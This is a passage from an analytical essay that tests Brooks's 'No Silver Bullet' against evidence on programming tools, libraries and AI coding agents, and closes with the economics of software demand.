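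O'Keefe (2016), in *Champollion meets Apollyon*, re-examined the Rosetta Code data and questioned how much the comparisons of program length mean. By his estimate, a C program is 1.23 times as long as the equivalent in Java, 1.54 times as long as in Python and 1.98 times as long as in Haskell, a functional language with static types. But when several people had solved the same task in the same language, the longest solution was typically about 1.6 times the length of the shortest. Layout alone made the C# programs 41% longer than they would have been with the braces packed tightly. Some solutions didn't compile, and others solved a different problem from the one described. Rosetta Code also doesn't record how long anyone took, so we can't tell from its data whether a shorter program saved its author any time.

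### Types and AI-written code

Types take less effort when an AI system writes the code, because the programmer no longer has to type them out. In 2025, Niels Mündler and colleagues reported a method that checks a program as a language model writes it and rules out any continuation that could not lead to a correctly typed program. On short TypeScript exercises, the method more than halved the number of programs that failed to compile, and more programs passed their tests.

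That experiment compared a model with and without the checks in a single typed language, so it doesn't show whether a coding agent works better in a typed language than in an untyped one. An agent that can run its program and read the errors may find many type mistakes without a checker, much as the students using Groovy did. If the pattern from the human experiments carries over, types should help an agent most in large code bases with unfamiliar libraries, and short exercises are a poor test of that.

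## What did interactive computing, IDEs and libraries add?

Most of a programmer's tools have little to do with the language she writes in. Terminals shorten the wait for a result, editors and debuggers help her find the right place in the code, and libraries spare her from writing some of it. Brooks expected little further gain from faster responses or better environments, but he expected more from libraries.

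### Interactive computing

A programmer debugging the payroll program has to remember many details, such as which tax table she suspects and what she changed before the last run. Under batch processing, she forgot such details while waiting for each run, and Brooks thought the worst effect might be that she gradually lost her grasp of the whole system.

Suppose a programmer needs 20 runs to find a fault. If she waits two hours for each run, as in the 1968 experiment by Sackman and colleagues, she waits 40 hours in total. At five minutes a run she waits 100 minutes, and at one second, 20 seconds. Cutting the wait to a tenth of a second saves another 18 seconds and reaches Brooks's limit, below which faster responses don't help her further. Most of the benefit of time-sharing was therefore a one-time gain.

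People in the 1968 experiment debugged 50% to 300% faster online. Brooks reported, without giving a figure, that most observers credited time-sharing with a major improvement, though a smaller one than high-level languages had brought.

The 100-millisecond limit matters only when the machine can respond almost immediately. Compiling a large system and running all its tests may still take hours, and people can lose their train of thought while they wait, just as they did with batch jobs. Brooks acknowledged that compiling "could stand a boost".

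### Finding the right code

An integrated development environment (IDE) combines an editor with tools for completing, navigating, building and debugging code. Its ancestors were Unix and Interlisp. Brooks wrote that people believed these had improved productivity by "integral factors", meaning at least a doubling, but he cited no measurement. He expected editors built for one language to do no more than free programmers from syntax errors and simple errors of meaning.

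Programmers lose more time looking for code than Brooks's remark about editors suggests. In *An Exploratory Study of How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Relevant Information*, Ko, Myers and colleagues (2006) recorded the screens of 10 students who knew Java well, for 70 minutes each. The students worked in Eclipse on a small drawing program they did not know, with 503 lines in nine files. They had to fix three faults and add two features. To imitate an office, the researchers interrupted them with an arithmetic problem about every three minutes.

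Excluding interruptions, the students spent 35% of their time on the mechanics of moving around the code. Each spent about 10 minutes scrolling within files and another five hunting through file lists and tabs. Eclipse had commands for jumping from a piece of code to the code it depended on, but only two of the ten students used them more than once. Five students put a hard task aside and came back to it later, and needed about a minute on average to find their place again.

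On average, 88% of the students' searches led to nothing they used later, and each student spent about 25 minutes reading irrelevant code. When the canvas didn't repaint properly after someone resized the window, eight of the nine students who tried to fix it searched for a method with "paint" in its name and found one, but it wasn't the cause.

By the formula, a perfect navigation tool would have made these students at most 1.54 times as fast. People who know a program well presumably scroll less, but people working on a much larger program have more places to look.

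Mik Kersten and Gail Murphy built Mylar, an Eclipse plug-in, to reduce this hunting. It gives each file and function a score that rises when the programmer selects or edits it and falls as she works elsewhere. The IDE hides everything with a low score. When she returns to an earlier bug, Mylar restores the files she was using for it.

Kersten and Murphy tested Mylar in a four-month field study in 2005. They recorded each volunteer's work in ordinary Eclipse for at least two weeks and then with Mylar, and measured the ratio of edits to selections in the IDE. Of the 99 people who signed up, 16 used the tool enough to be included. The ratio rose for 13 of them. The median change was an increase of about 36%, and individual changes ranged from −27% to +172%.

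A higher ratio suggests less hunting for each change, but Kersten and Murphy did not time the same task with and without Mylar, so the result doesn't show that it made people 36% more productive. The 16 participants had also chosen to try Mylar and keep using it, so the people it didn't suit had mostly dropped out.

### Asking a program why

Experiments on debugging have found larger effects. A conventional debugger pauses a program at a line the programmer chooses, so she has to guess where the fault is first. Amy Ko and Brad Myers built a debugger called the Whyline, which records a run of the program. The programmer picks something on the screen and asks why it appeared, or why something else didn't happen, and the Whyline shows the chain of events that led to that result.

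The first version of the Whyline worked with Alice, a simple language for making animated 3D worlds. Ko and Myers gave nine people 90 minutes to build a Pac-Man game, five with the Whyline and four without it. Six debugging problems came up in both groups, and people with the Whyline solved them 7.8 times as fast on average but completed only about 40% more of the game's six parts. These results are consistent if debugging had taken about a third of the time, since doing a third of a job 7.8 times as fast makes the whole job 1.4 times as fast. The groups were tiny, though, and Ko and Myers kept improving the tool between sessions.

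Crystal, another tool from the same line of work, answers such questions about commands in applications that non-programmers use. *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program* (2010) reports that people in laboratory studies of Crystal completed 30% more tasks and worked 20% faster.

Ko and Myers then built a Java version of the Whyline and tested it on 20 master's students in software engineering, half of whom used a conventional debugger with the same screen layout instead. The students had 30 minutes to find the cause of each of two real bugs in a 150,000-line program. All ten students with the Whyline solved the easier problem, in half the time the other group took, while only three of the ten with the conventional debugger solved it. Four students with the Whyline solved the harder problem, and nobody without it did.

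The students only had to find the cause and recommend a change. Neither group could edit the program, which ruled out a common way of debugging. Ko and Myers also observed that the Whyline was better at leading people to the faulty method than at helping them understand what was wrong with it. The tool records what the program did but has no information about what it should have done. In Brooks's terms, it speeds up the search but leaves the programmer to work out the conceptual error.

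Large gains in debugging speed save a much smaller share of the whole working week. In the Microsoft surveys, developers spent 9% of the week on debugging by one measure and 14% of a typical day on fixing bugs by another. Doubling the speed of that work would save about 5% to 7% of their time. A gain as large as the one in the Alice experiment would save 8% to 12%.

### What tools are worth on a whole project

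Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, tried to estimate how much tools help over a whole project. His Constructive Cost Model (COCOMO), published in 1981, drew on 63 completed projects. It predicts effort from the number of lines a team has to deliver, then multiplies that by a factor for each of 15 circumstances.

| Circumstance | Worst rating | Best rating | Worst divided by best |
|---|---|---|---|
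| Capability of the analysts | 1.46 | 0.71 | 2.06 |
| Capability of the programmers | 1.42 | 0.70 | 2.03 |
| Use of software tools | 1.24 | 0.83 | 1.49 |
| Wait for the computer | 1.15 | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Experience with the language | 1.14 | 0.95 | 1.20 |

According to the model, a team with the poorest tools needs about 1.5 times the effort of a team with the best. Moving from waits of more than 12 hours to interactive computing reduces effort by a further factor of 1.3. This is smaller than most of the gains in the 1968 experiment, as expected, since that experiment timed only debugging. The two ratings for staff capability together change effort by a factor of 4.2, nearly three times the factor for tools. Boehm and colleagues later refitted the model to 161 projects as COCOMO II, and found a factor of 1.5 for tools again and about 3.5 for staff.

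If tools remove only accidental difficulty, a factor of 1.5 means that at least a third of the worst-equipped teams' effort went into accidental difficulty that the best tools could remove. But the multipliers combine statistical fitting with expert judgement, and well-equipped teams may also be better managed. The model can't measure the effect of tools that nobody had yet built. It also takes the number of lines as given, so it leaves out the effort saved by writing a shorter program, which is the main way a library saves effort.

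### Libraries and reuse

A programmer who calls a library routine for reading dates doesn't have to type the code or work out the rules for leap years. Somebody else has already done the essential work of figuring out those rules. Brooks therefore treated reuse, like buying a software package, as a way to reduce essential difficulty.

In 1994, Wayne Lim published results from two groups at Hewlett-Packard that built products partly from their own reusable components. He reported productivity gains of 57% and 40%, with 51% and 24% fewer defects per line. One of the groups also brought its product to market in 42% less time. But Lim counted reused code as output. By that measure, a team that writes 1,000 lines a month and adds 500 old ones shows a gain of 50%, even if it would not otherwise have written those 500 lines.

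Victor Basili, Lionel Briand and Walcélio Melo found something similar in 1996 among eight student teams at the University of Maryland, who built comparable systems in C++ and could use existing libraries. Teams that reused more code had fewer defects, spent less time on rework and were more productive. The teams decided for themselves how much to reuse, so the better programmers may simply have reused more.

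In 2007 Parastoo Mohagheghi and Reidar Conradi reviewed eleven industrial studies of reuse from 1994 to 2005, none of which was an experiment. The best-supported finding was that reuse is associated with fewer faults for a given amount of code. The evidence on productivity was weaker, and much of it concerned what the reviewers called apparent productivity, which counts reused code as output, as Lim did.

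In *"No Silver Bullet" Refired* (1995), Brooks asked why software reuse had spread so slowly. Capers Jones told him that experienced programmers drew about 30% of their code from private collections, while companies that organised reuse aimed for 75%. Brooks thought a large part of the obstacle was having to learn the libraries. Some had more than 3,000 classes, and many of their objects needed 10 to 20 settings. Van Snyder, of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, pointed out that mathematicians had long shared routines successfully. Their code is hard to write, but mathematics has exact names for what each routine does, so a user can easily tell whether it fits.

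A reusable component also needs enough users to be worth building. By the estimates Brooks gave, it takes two or three times the effort of a one-off. Suppose that finding and learning it then takes each project a fifth of the effort of writing it from scratch. A component that took three times the effort saves work overall from the fourth project onwards, and one that took twice the effort from the third. Few pieces of a single company's code may be reused that often. Tom DeMarco told Brooks that the reusable modules tended to be generic ones, such as databases, and that companies could now buy those.

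### What the open-source estimate counts

Open-source software, which anyone may use and change free of charge, spreads the cost of a component over far more users. In 2024 Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated the cost of replacing it. According to The Decoder's *Open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation of the global economy*, they combined data on the open-source code inside companies' products with data on the code that runs on companies' websites. They estimated that rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company had to write its own copy of what it uses, the total would be $8.8 trillion, more than 2,000 times as much. For comparison, the world spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020.

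The larger figure depends heavily on assumptions, and the Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. According to mvark's *Code for Free, Worth Trillions* (2025), the researchers counted lines of code, used COCOMO II to estimate the time needed to write them, and priced that time at global wages.

The $8.8 trillion is the total cost if every company wrote its own replacements for the open-source packages it uses. If those packages vanished, many companies would instead buy a substitute, share the cost of writing one, or go without, so the figure is a poor guide to how much they would lose. The method also values a package by its length. By this measure, the Multics drum program would have lost about four fifths of its value when a colleague of Corbató's cut it from 50,000 words to 10,000.

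The estimate also doesn't show how much faster programmers work because libraries exist. It leaves out the time they spend choosing packages, learning them and keeping them up to date, and it doesn't separate the essential work they avoid from the accidental. The ratio of 2,000 between the two totals measures how many times companies use the same code, weighted by the cost of writing it, as in Brooks's argument about *n* copies of a program.

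### Were the returns from environments marginal?

Brooks expected a "marginal" return from further work on programming environments but gave no figure. If he meant that each new tool would save a few per cent of a programmer's week, the debugging experiments support him. He was less clearly right about the combined effect of all the tools.

The people Brooks consulted in 1995 disagreed. Jones believed that of two equivalent COBOL programs written ten years apart, the one written with structured methods, a disciplined way of organising design and code, would show a threefold gain. Some of that gain could come from other improvements made in those ten years. Ed Yourdon reported a fivefold improvement from workstations and software tools, which would be far from marginal, while DeMarco had seen nothing near tenfold from all the techniques combined. Yourdon's and DeMarco's views don't strictly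 conflict, because Yourdon was describing people he had noticed and DeMarco was describing whole organisations. None of the three gave Brooks records that a reader could check.

In *Against essential and accidental complexity*, Dan Luu thinks that Brooks misjudged the future of nearly every kind of tool he considered. One example is version control, the software that records changes to a shared code base and combines different people's work. Microsoft had no system that could handle the 30 million lines of Windows 2000 and also let teams work on separate branches, so developers copied the entire source code and merged the copies by hand. The team's 1,400 developers could merge at most 100 changes on a good day, so each developer could merge a change about once every 14 working days. Luu estimates that better version control, better testing tools and faster machines could easily have brought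 a tenfold speedup.

That speedup would apply to merging changes. The team's output would probably have grown by less, because developers who can merge only about once every three weeks presumably make bigger changes and do other work in between. Still, the delay was serious and unrelated to what Windows was supposed to do, and Brooks's list of promising tools included nothing to address it. The closest was his suggestion that a shared database could help a team keep track of details, which he thought might be the biggest gain still to come from programming environments.

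Luu makes a similar case about build systems, which turn source code into a running program. In 1995 Brooks thought that building a large system every day might be too much work, and he noted that Bell Northern Research built weekly. Many companies later automated the process enough to build and test the combined code after every change. Luu thinks this alone should at least double productivity on a large project compared with weekly builds, because people learn sooner when their changes conflict.

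His third case is a small job of his own, in which he had to copy log files from many machines and sort through about a terabyte of text. He estimates that a program to do the copying, with reasonable error handling, would have taken more than ten times as long to write in 1986. Sorting the entries took him a few minutes with a library for matching patterns in text, and he thinks it would probably have taken at least an hour without it. He says he can still draw graphs at least twice as fast with the ggplot library as with any rival library.

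Luu also describes a query of his company's performance data that used about a year of processor time but finished in minutes because many processors shared the work. He calculates that such a query would have needed about ten Cray-2 supercomputers in 1986, and he cites a total of 27 ever made. Nobody would have attempted the query then, so Brooks did not count the difficulty that faster machines later removed.

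These are one engineer's estimates, and nobody timed the 1986 versions. Luu also chose jobs that modern tools suit well. When a job would once have been impractical, its speedup is only an upper limit on the gain in value, like the figure for the new mix of work in METR's analysis. For example, a query that would have needed ten supercomputers in 1986 may be useful today without being worth what it would have cost then.

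The case for a large cumulative gain rests partly on multiplying such figures. Multiplying three for the move from assembly language, two for scripting languages, 1.5 for tools, 1.3 for interactive computing and 1.5 for reuse gives about 18. But this is valid only if every gain applies to the whole job and none of them overlap. The figures for languages cover only coding and debugging, Lim's measure may inflate the figure for reuse, and a good tool rating in COCOMO may partly reflect the same progress as a short wait for the computer. The rest of the case is testimony like Yourdon's and jobs like Luu's, which people now do routinely and once could not. Nobody seems to have asked two groups of programmers to build the same system, one with the tools of 1986 and the other with modern ones, although even a small experiment would be enough to detect a tenfold difference.

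## Have AI coding agents broken Brooks's limit?

With compilers, debuggers and libraries, the programmer still writes the program. A coding agent takes an instruction in ordinary language, then writes the code, runs it and corrects it over many steps. In 1986 Brooks considered artificial intelligence as a possible silver bullet and did not believe it was one.

### Why Brooks doubted AI

Brooks took expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules gathered from specialists, more seriously than any other kind of AI. He thought they could suggest tests or keep track of which bugs were common, and would help most by giving inexperienced programmers the accumulated wisdom of the best ones. He expected little from talking to computers, because the hard part of building software was "deciding what to say, not saying it".

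He also discussed "automatic programming", generating a program from a statement of the problem. The computer scientist David Parnas had called the term a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers then had. In most cases, Parnas argued, somebody still had to specify how to solve the problem, not just what it was. Brooks knew of exceptions, such as programs that generate sorting routines, but in those cases a few parameters describe the problem and experts already know many ways to solve it. He could not see how to extend this approach to ordinary software.

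That doubt has proved wrong. A developer can now describe a bug in the payroll program in plain English, and an agent can find the relevant file, write a fix and run the tests without anyone specifying the method. Brooks also repeated Parnas's complaint that AI had no common body of techniques, since speech recognition had little in common with image recognition, but the same kind of neural network now handles speech, images and code.

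Brooks's remark that the hard part of building software is deciding what to say has held up better. It implies a limit on the gain from an agent that only writes down what people have decided, but that limit doesn't apply to an agent that also makes some of the decisions.

### Randomised trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* found that AI slowed developers down on real work. METR ran the experiment with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor, an IDE with a built-in agent.

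METR found that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. METR found signs that the developers' deep knowledge of their code and the size of the projects limited how much AI could help. The developers also accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. METR warned against applying the result to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

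In August 2025 METR began a follow-up study with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who returned from the first study took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These are speedups of 1.22 and 1.04, and both intervals include zero effect. Even the favourable ends of the intervals give speedups of only 1.61 and 1.18.

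METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off more of them. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that they estimated would take 20 hours by hand and two with AI, a tenfold gain. Another completed none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI. Participants who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task took.

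The missing tasks could raise the overall gain substantially without bringing it near tenfold. Suppose a returning developer spends 30% of her week on tasks she would hold back, and AI makes those ten times faster while the rest speeds up by a factor of 1.22. Her whole week then goes about 1.7 times as fast.

Earlier trials tested simpler tools that suggest code as the programmer types. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), by Sida Peng and colleagues, reports a trial in which programmers wrote a basic web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot took 56% less time, but the exercise had a clear specification and the programmers could see the tests their program had to pass. Elise Paradis and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a more realistic task in 2024 and estimated a time saving of about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues ran field experiments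 at three companies and found that developers with Copilot completed about 26% more tasks, measured in pull requests, whose size can change when people start using AI.

### Pull requests at one company

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged per month within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there, from January 2024 to April 2026.

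The average active developer opened 2.09 times as many pull requests a month in April 2026 as in early 2025, up from 21.2 to 44.3. Some of that growth may have had causes other than AI. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they started using AI, relative to their colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI use at April 2026 levels multiplied pull requests by 1.46. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting AI at 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods count some of AI's effect as part of the general trend, but they also stress that developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

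The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was 44% in repositories (stores of a project's code and its history) created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from zero. METR's first trial also took place in old, large projects, so the age of the code may explain part of the difference between the studies. Spending on Claude Code, the company's main agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and its cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

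Much of the pressure fell on the people who review code. Pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from 19% to 84%.

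Brooks counted testing the design as essential work, so it matters whether the automated reviewers did that work or nobody did. The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality did not collapse. But He and colleagues note that this measure misses outages and code that will be hard to maintain.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects at 224 AI organisations, where people continued to review about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The review rate for AI pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it. Among the paper's "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%.

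### From code written to software used

A company's pull requests are not yet finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, through each step from writing code to publishing a release. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because many developers now use AI without leaving a public trace.

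The table gives output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been. Supervised agents work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work alone and submit the result.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All tools, including autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.3 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
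| Pull requests | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The last column adds the gains that Demirer and colleagues estimated separately for each kind of tool, using partly different groups of developers. Its figure for releases includes no gain from autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases themselves.

Brooks's formula can produce this pattern. If AI makes writing code 17.3 times faster and total output rises by a factor of 1.3, coding must have taken about a quarter of the time before AI. Line counts exaggerate the speedup because agents tend to write longer code, but even with a fivefold speedup the share would be only 29%. Both shares lie within the range that time studies have found for coding. If coding took one sixth of the time, as Brooks estimated, a 17.3-fold speedup would raise output by a factor of 1.19. The agreement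 is weak evidence, though, because adjusting coding's share lets the formula match almost any gain.

Demirer and colleagues tested the idea more strictly by fitting all the steps at once. They assume that each step needs both material from the step before and fresh effort, such as reviewing the code and making it fit together. If the material grows by a factor *A* while the effort stays the same, output at that step grows by

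[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly the step's output depends on the material, and σ measures how easily extra material makes up for missing effort. When σ is one half, the expression becomes 1/((1 − θ) + θ/*A*), which is the speedup formula with θ in place of *f* and *A* in place of *s*.

The autocomplete figures fit best with σ at about 0.25 and θ at about 0.75, so extra code substitutes for effort even less easily than the speedup formula implies. With these values, unlimited code would raise output at the next step by a factor of at most 1.59. After all five steps, it would raise releases by a factor of at most 1.09, close to the 1.10 that Demirer and colleagues measured for autocomplete.

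Supervised agents did better, probably because they also help with later steps such as preparing pull requests. The limit therefore rises whenever a tool takes over another step. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers expect better AI to ease the remaining bottlenecks.

The figures for releases are the least certain. Few developers publish releases regularly, so the sample is small, and the gain varied from 29% for Claude Code to about zero for two other agents. Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would inflate the measured gain. To check this, the researchers looked at people who had adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Their commits rose by 23% in the long run. Supervised agents raised commits by 109%, so a busy period could explain only part of the gain.

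More software has reached the public, but people don't seem to use more of it. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Each month's new apps still received roughly the same total number of ratings in their first three months, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. New Chrome extensions also multiplied without a rise in downloads. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more time to find and try them. These figures leave out software that companies write for their own use.

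### Self-reported gains and shares of code

Companies often publicise how much of their code AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. At the company that He and colleagues studied, an internal label marked about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored by April 2026. Outsiders can rarely check such figures, and companies don't all count the same thing. On public GitHub, Claude Code had signed more than 5% of commits by early 2026, but developers can also commit an agent's work under their own names.

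Brooks's nine tenths refers to working time, so AI writing 90% of the code does not necessarily meet his condition. At the company where 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI's work, the average active developer opened only about twice as many as before. A programmer who reads everything an agent writes may spend most of her day on that.

People's estimates of their own gains are higher than the gains most trials have found, but far below tenfold. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had made their work about three times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had judged their speed in the first trial.

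### Half a million lines in eleven days

The strongest case for a tenfold gain is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In 2026 its developers used AI agents to translate 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust, two languages for fast low-level software, in 11 days. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025, so it has an interest in the result.

No team did the same port manually for comparison, but the speed would be hard to match by hand. Ten people would each have had to translate about 490 lines every day, and get all the code working together, to finish in 110 days. The gain on this job was very probably more than tenfold.

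A port is unusual because its specification already exists. If someone ported the payroll program, the old code would show how to handle an employee who changes jobs in the middle of a month, so nobody would need to ask the client. An agent can also run both programs on the same inputs, check the new output against the old, and correct its own mistakes without waiting for a person.

The remaining work is mostly representation. The Rust compiler checks which part of a program is responsible for each piece of memory, while Zig leaves this to the programmer, so the translator must make some new decisions. But Brooks classed mistakes in handling memory as errors of representation. If nine tenths or more of a port is accidental difficulty, a tenfold gain is possible by his arithmetic. The effect on a whole team depends on how much of its work is like this. If ports and similar jobs take a tenth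 of its time, making them ten times faster speeds up the team by about 10%.

As with the jobs Luu chose, the time saved is only an upper limit on the value, because the developers might never have spent years on the port by hand.

Even with an existing program to copy, agents can miss part of the specification. In *Let's talk about LLMs* (2026), the web developer James Bennett describes how the internet company Cloudflare used agents to rebuild Next.js, a framework for making websites. The first public release could not run the basic default application and apparently had many security holes. The team had copied the original tests feature by feature and left out some that had been added after earlier failures, including one for a security check. Those tests recorded decisions that were missing from the list of features.

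### Do agents decide as well as write?

Bennett thinks Brooks's limit still holds. He builds web applications, and he spends most of his time finding out what people want, dividing up the work, testing prototypes and reviewing code. Tools could already generate the skeleton of such an application twenty years ago. He would be surprised if removing all the remaining accidental difficulty even doubled productivity in many mature fields. He quotes an example from the chief executive of the software company Tailscale, in which an agent writes a change in 3 minutes instead of 30 but a reviewer still takes five hours to get to it, so the change arrives only 9% faster.

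Bennett concludes that anyone who accepts Brooks's argument must reject a tenfold gain from language models. This conclusion follows only if language models do little or no essential work, which is the point in dispute.

Wes McKinney, who created the Python data library pandas, supports the premise from his own experience. He hardly writes code by hand any more, and his agents produce large amounts of it in Go, a language he has never written. He finds them excellent at tidying code and writing tests, but weak on subtle design problems that have no precedent in the code they learned from. They also create new accidental difficulty. Once his projects reach about 100,000 lines, the agents start to struggle with the bloated code that earlier agents wrote. McKinney won't predict whether this limit will last, since the models are improving quickly. But he doesn't see how even a flawless agent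 would make it easier to work out what to build.

Brooks's own proposals provide a case for the opposite view. He thought that buying software and building quick prototypes reduced essential difficulty, and agents offer something like both. An agent that has learned from many payroll programs can supply a rule for employees who change jobs mid-month before anyone has thought to ask for one. Other people have already done the essential work, much as they have for bought software. The agent can also build a rough version quickly, so the client finds out sooner what she wants. If agents reduce essential work in these ways, the ceiling of 1/(1 − *f*) doesn't apply to the speedup they provide.

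The agent's rule may still be wrong for this firm, and somebody who knows the firm has to notice. McKinney's point about precedent suggests that agents can do essential work where many people have solved a similar problem, but much less of it where nobody has.

Most existing trials can't settle the dispute because the developers started from already defined tasks, and both views predict that agents will speed up such work. A better experiment would give teams with and without agents the same vague request from a client, let them work until the client accepted the result, and record how many hours people spent deciding what to build. Independent reviewers could then count the conceptual errors in the finished software.

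If agents remove only accidental difficulty, the hours spent deciding should stay about the same, and the total gain should level off no matter how good the models get. If agents also do essential work, those hours should fall without a rise in conceptual errors. If teams vary about as much as individual programmers do, about five teams per group would be enough to detect a tenfold difference, though each project might take months.

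Until someone runs that experiment, the best clue is whether gains continue to grow as models improve. Demirer and colleagues found that among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, the gain in commits held steady for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model in November 2025. Autocomplete users, whose tool did not change during the study, showed no such rise. But commits come early in the development process, and the same pattern in software releases would be better evidence that agents were taking over the harder work. A study of one company by He and colleagues looked for jumps in pull requests after three model releases, but could not separate them from the company's growing use of AI. A made-up release date in August 2025 showed as large an effect as the real ones.

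## What happens to the amount of programming when software gets cheaper to write?

Every advance from the FORTRAN compiler to the coding agent has made some programs cheaper to write. Those programs take less work, but lower prices also bring in jobs that nobody would have ordered before. A firm that wouldn't pay $100,000 for a holiday planner to go with its payroll program, for example, may well pay $20,000. Whether programmers end up with more work or less depends on how much more software customers order when the price falls.

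The elasticity of demand measures how strongly the quantity people buy responds to a change in price. A 1% price cut raises that quantity by about 0.5% if the elasticity is 0.5, and by about 2% if it is 2.

### From price to hours

Suppose the elasticity, *e*, is the same at every price. At a price *p*, customers then buy

*Q* = *Ap*^(−*e*)

where *A* stands for everything else that affects demand, such as how many firms own computers. If the cost of a unit of software falls by a factor *k* and the price falls with it, customers buy *A*(*p*/*k*)^(−*e*), which is *k*^*e* times as much as before. Each unit now takes 1/*k* as many hours to write, so total programming hours change by a factor of

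*k*^*e* / *k* = *k*^(*e* − 1)

Hours rise if the elasticity is above 1 and fall if it is below 1. The table gives the results when programming becomes five times cheaper, as multiples of the old amounts.

| Elasticity | Output | Programming hours | Programming hours if programming is only half the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1.3 | 8.1 | 1.6 | 0.39 |

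The output and hours in the second and third columns are calculated by assuming that programmers' labour is the only cost and that sellers pass on the whole saving. The last column drops the first assumption. If half the price covers things the tool doesn't affect, such as sales and support, a fivefold gain in programming cuts the price by only 40%. At an elasticity of 1.3, customers then buy 1.9 times as much, and hours fall to 39% of their original level. The elasticity would have to be about 3.2 to keep hours steady. If sellers kept the whole saving as profit, hours would fall to a fifth whatever the elasticity.

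### Coal, cloth and steel

The best-known case of a large response comes from coal. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the British economist Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would not make Britain's coal last longer, because "new modes of economy will lead to an increase of consumption". If a ton of iron takes less coal, ironmaking becomes more profitable, so investors build more furnaces. Iron gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and the extra furnaces can burn more coal than the greater efficiency saves. Economists now call the added consumption a rebound, or the Jevons paradox when total consumption rises.

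Jevons's example was Scotland, where ironmakers cut the coal they used per ton of iron to less than a third between 1830 and 1863, while their total coal consumption rose tenfold. If coal corresponds to programming hours and iron to software, total hours would rise even though each unit of software took less than a third as many. But Britain was also building railways in those decades and needed more iron anyway, so better furnaces can't explain all of the growth. Jevons also warned against overlooking the higher cost of buying and maintaining an improved engine. AI tools have a similar cost. One company spent $856 a month on Claude Code for each developer, which is about 8% of the median US developer's pay.

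The economist James Bessen studied the same effect on jobs in *Automation and Jobs* (2019), using two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries. Employment grew alongside productivity for many decades before further productivity gains came with job losses. He attributes this to a change in the elasticity of demand. When cloth is expensive and people own few clothes, a lower price sells a lot more cloth, but it sells little more once their wardrobes are full. US makers of broadwoven textiles employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen attributes some of the losses in manufacturing to trade, but most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

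Bessen's findings cast doubt on the assumption that the elasticity is constant. Suppose software becomes five times cheaper while the elasticity is 1.3, and then five times cheaper again after the elasticity has fallen to 0.5. Programming hours first rise to 1.6 times their original level, then fall to 0.72 times the original level. So even if past improvements increased the amount of programming work, the next one may not.

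### Packages and spreadsheets

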